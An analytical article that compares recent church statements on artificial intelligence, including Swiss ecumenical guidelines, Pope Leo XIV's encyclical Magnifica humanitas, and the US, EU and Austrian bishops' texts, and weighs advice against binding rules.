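Journalists called the Swiss text "ten commandments". The Evangelical Church in Germany had already applied the biblical Ten Commandments, one by one, to digital society in its memorandum *Freiheit digital* ("Digital Freedom"), published in April 2021. For example, the memorandum discusses the problem of being reachable at all hours under the commandment to rest on the Sabbath, and automated weapons under the ban on killing.

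Following the Ten Commandments has an advantage over choosing ten topics freely, because the text has to address killing. The disadvantage is that some commandments are less relevant to computers than others. The Swiss churches would also have had difficulty with this form because they number the commandments differently. "You shall not kill" is the fifth for Catholics and the sixth for the Reformed, who count the ban on images separately.

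### What Pope Leo argues in *Magnifica humanitas*

*Magnifica humanitas* is dated 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum novarum*, in which Leo XIII wrote about workers in the industrial revolution. That earlier encyclical began modern Catholic social teaching, the church's doctrine on work, property and the state. In a June statement documented in Kathpress' *Künstliche Intelligenz, Ordensleben, Vorsitzendenwahl*, the Austrian bishops said the new encyclical updates and deepens this teaching. The parallel extends to the argument, since Leo XIII was concerned with factory owners and their workers, and Leo XIV is concerned with the people who control AI and everyone else.

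Much of Pope Leo's argument is about power. In the extract published by Hallo Wippingen, he quotes Pope Francis's 2015 warning that those with the knowledge, and above all the money, to use technology gain an impressive hold over all of humanity. Francis was writing about technology in general. He also coined the phrase "technocratic paradigm" for the habit of treating the world as raw material for technical control, and Leo applies it to digital power. Leo regards AI as a valuable tool that calls for caution, and he discusses who should be responsible for it and how to govern it.

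Judging by its headings on the Vatican's website, the third chapter sets human limitation and the human heart against transhumanism and posthumanism. For him the true "more than human" is grace, through which God, rather than an implant, raises people above themselves. The chapter ends with Augustine's two cities, one built on love of self and the other on love of God. In the next chapter he applies this to truth, work and freedom, and gives schools a central role.

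The Vatican's earlier note *Antiqua et nova* dealt mainly with how human intelligence differs from artificial intelligence, so the encyclical is the more political document. Kirchschlaeger (2026) writes in *“AI” as a Challenge to Human Dignity* that the encyclical's main political demand is global regulation with independent and effective oversight. He presents this as support for his own proposals, so he isn't a neutral source, but Kenny also reports that the Pope called for international guidelines.

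Readers who don't believe in grace will probably find the reply to transhumanism unpersuasive. But they can still accept the argument about power, because the claim that a few companies control too much doesn't depend on grace or on Augustine.

### Bishops in the United States, the EU and Austria

The ten steps from the US bishops' conference (USCCB) must date from May 2026 or later, because they quote the Pope's statement that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human." The steps are short imperatives, and seven have a fairly close counterpart among the Swiss headlines. For example, "Be Responsible Stewards of Creation" corresponds to guideline 8, and "Defend Truth in the Digital Age" to guideline 5. The other three concern children and the vulnerable, the dignity of work, and international cooperation.

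Conversely, the US list has no step on bodily experience or on forming a personality. Churches have long experience with both, since they visit the sick and teach confirmation classes. The US bishops seem to have focused more on society as a whole.

COMECE, the commission through which the EU bishops act together, met in Brussels from 14 to 16 October 2026 (Kruse, 2026, *EU-bisschoppen*), and its declaration on AI appeared on 19 October. The bishops address their appeal to the EU and its member states, according to ICN's *EU Bishops issue declaration on Artificial Intelligence*. EWTN News' *EU bishops set out 8 principles* (2026) reports that the declaration bases AI governance on dignity, solidarity and peace. The bishops want human dignity to take priority in EU legislation and warn against letting AI become a source of discrimination, exclusion or manipulation, Kathpress reports. They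 welcome the EU's existing rules but want more leadership from Brussels.

At their autumn assembly in Salzburg, the Austrian bishops adopted the first framework on AI for the Catholic Church in Austria and its institutions. It is addressed to their own staff and takes effect once the bishops' conference publishes it in its official gazette. Kathpress' *Pfarrgemeinderatswahlen, KI-Regeln, Lebensschutz, Familien, Klimaschutz, Personalia* contains the announcement of 12 November.

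Its central provision allows AI only a supporting role in sacraments, preaching, liturgy and pastoral care. It forbids replacing human relationships, pastoral conversations, community or rituals with AI. Each diocese must appoint a person responsible for AI, and these officers will meet in a national working group with specialists in data protection, IT and theological ethics.

### The texts side by side

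| Text | Who speaks | To whom | On what ground | Main concrete demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss guidelines (October 2026) | Five Protestant, Catholic, Old Catholic and evangelical bodies | Church leaders, congregations and church organisations, and also the public | God creates and addresses every human being | Enter nothing under pastoral confidentiality into AI |
| Evangelical Alliance's working paper (2025) | A project group with the Alliance's support | Congregations and Christian organisations | The image of God, responsibility for creation, the fall | Check and label AI content, keep personal data out, write your own guidelines |
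| *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026) | The Pope | Catholics and the wider world | Human dignity, grace and Catholic social teaching | Global regulation with independent oversight |
| US bishops' ten steps (2026) | One Catholic bishops' conference | No single group | The inherent dignity of all human life | Ten general aims, including protection of children and international cooperation |
| EU bishops' declaration (October 2026) | The Catholic bishops of the EU | The EU and its member states | Human dignity, the EU's founding values and the encyclical | Lead on regulation, put dignity first in legislation, build up digital capacity |
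| Austrian framework (November 2026) | One Catholic bishops' conference | The Catholic Church in Austria and its institutions | The Christian view of the person, dignity and freedom | Use AI only as support in worship and pastoral care, appoint an AI officer in each diocese |

### Does a joint text have to be vaguer?

A list of ten short sentences will be general whoever writes it. A single church wrote the US steps, and they are just as general as the Swiss headlines. This counts against the explanation that the Swiss headlines are general because the five bodies disagree about the papacy and baptism. The German initiative for child-appropriate AI also counts against it, since Protestants and Catholics there agreed on demands for new legal duties.

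Writing together limited which authorities the Swiss churches could appeal to. Catholic bishops can cite an encyclical as teaching that their members ought to take seriously, but a free-church elder has no reason to accept something because the Pope wrote it. The churches' disagreement about sacraments also ruled out a provision like the Austrian one or the German bishops' rejection of confessing to an AI.

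The Swiss text can reach people who would ignore a Catholic document. It also covers a wider range of traditions than most ecumenical texts. The World Council of Churches in Geneva, to which the Roman Catholic Church doesn't belong, published a text on AI in June 2025. Kenny reports that it applies principles such as inclusion, accessibility and accountability to the Council's own communications. Because it applies to only one organisation, it is easier to follow but less interesting to others.

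### Advice and rules

Whether a text gives advice or rules matters more to a parish than whether it is ecumenical or Catholic. Suppose a parish wants to put a chatbot on its website that talks to lonely people at night. Guideline 2 gives the parish council something to discuss but doesn't settle the matter. The Swiss confidentiality rule may not settle it either, because it most naturally covers what staff enter, and here the lonely people would be entering their own secrets.

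Under the Austrian framework, the parish may use the chatbot to offer to arrange a visit, because that supports pastoral care, but having it conduct the pastoral conversation itself breaks the rule. The parish could object that the chatbot replaces nothing if these people have nobody else to talk to, and the word "replace" allows that reading. But the parish can at least ask the AI officer in its diocese.

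The Swiss rule is stricter in one respect. Read literally, it forbids a pastor from using an interpreting app in a conversation with a refugee. The Austrian provision on pastoral care would allow the app as support, though the Austrian framework may have separate rules on data.

It was also easier for the Austrian bishops to make rules. If they all agree, they can introduce the same rules nearly everywhere at once, and unlike most Swiss dioceses, theirs collect the church contributions and employ many of the pastoral staff themselves. The Austrian rules may not fully cover the religious orders, which run many hospitals and schools, because a bishop has only limited authority over them. The bishops say the conference of religious orders is involved in the working group, but this does not necessarily mean that every hospital run by an order must follow the rules.

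The joint guidelines don't prevent the Swiss bishops from adopting similar rules for Catholics. In July 2026, the Protestant Evangelische Agentur der Landeskirche Hannovers issued twelve rules of its own, in almost the reverse order to the Swiss text. The first seven deal with law and technology, the next two with quality and fairness, and the last three with the Christian interpretation. An employee who reads only the first half will therefore learn what she may do with a membership list, but perhaps not why a church in particular should care. The agency followed its own advice on openness by disclosing on the cover that Microsoft Copilot and DALL-E 3 generated the picture.

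### Demands on churches and on governments

The Swiss churches start with their own conduct, while the EU bishops start with the conduct of governments. The Swiss order has some merit, because a church that asks companies to protect personal data loses credibility if its own secretaries paste parishioners' letters into a free chatbot. But a parish's good conduct does not influence how a company in California trains its models, and only governments can force the company to change.

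The EU bishops address institutions that can do this. They may achieve more for Swiss parishes than guideline 9 does, since the parishes mostly use the same products as everyone else in Europe and companies often adapt those products to EU law. However, the bishops' reported demands are broad. Asking members of the European Parliament to put human dignity first doesn't help them much in deciding whether to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as the Commission proposed in 2025. Supporters of a delay would say that badly prepared rules don't protect anyone's dignity.

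Some bishops have been more specific than the Swiss guidelines. Heiner Wilmer, who chairs the German Bishops' Conference, doesn't want algorithms to decide on access to work, education or medical treatment, a demand that could become law with little rewriting. He also warned against a future in which only a rich and powerful elite can use the new systems, Kathpress reports. Bishop Bangerter raised the same concern when the Swiss guidelines appeared, but his wording was too general for a law.

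### Weapons, jobs, children and treaties

None of the ten Swiss headlines mentions weapons, jobs, children or international agreements, all of which come up in other church texts. The headlines indicate what the churches chose to emphasise, but the full text may still cover these topics, since the headlines also omit its best-known rule, the ban on entering confidences into AI.

Each of the four subjects would fit under one of the guidelines. Children would fit best under guideline 3, and jobs under guideline 6 or 9. Rita Famos named work among the things that AI is changing, so at least one signatory had the subject in mind. International agreements would fit under guideline 9, because Switzerland can't set limits for foreign companies by itself.

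Weapons would fit under guideline 4 or 9. The Austrian bishops headed their June statement on the encyclical "Disarm AI and strengthen what is human". "Disarm" may refer to more than weapons here, such as taking aggression out of the competition between companies and states. The World Council of Churches has signed a civil-society statement on AI in warfare, according to a headline in Ecumenical News. Two of the five bodies, the Protestant Church in Switzerland and the Christian Catholic Church, belong to the Council, so they are already linked through it to a position on the subject, whatever the joint text contains.
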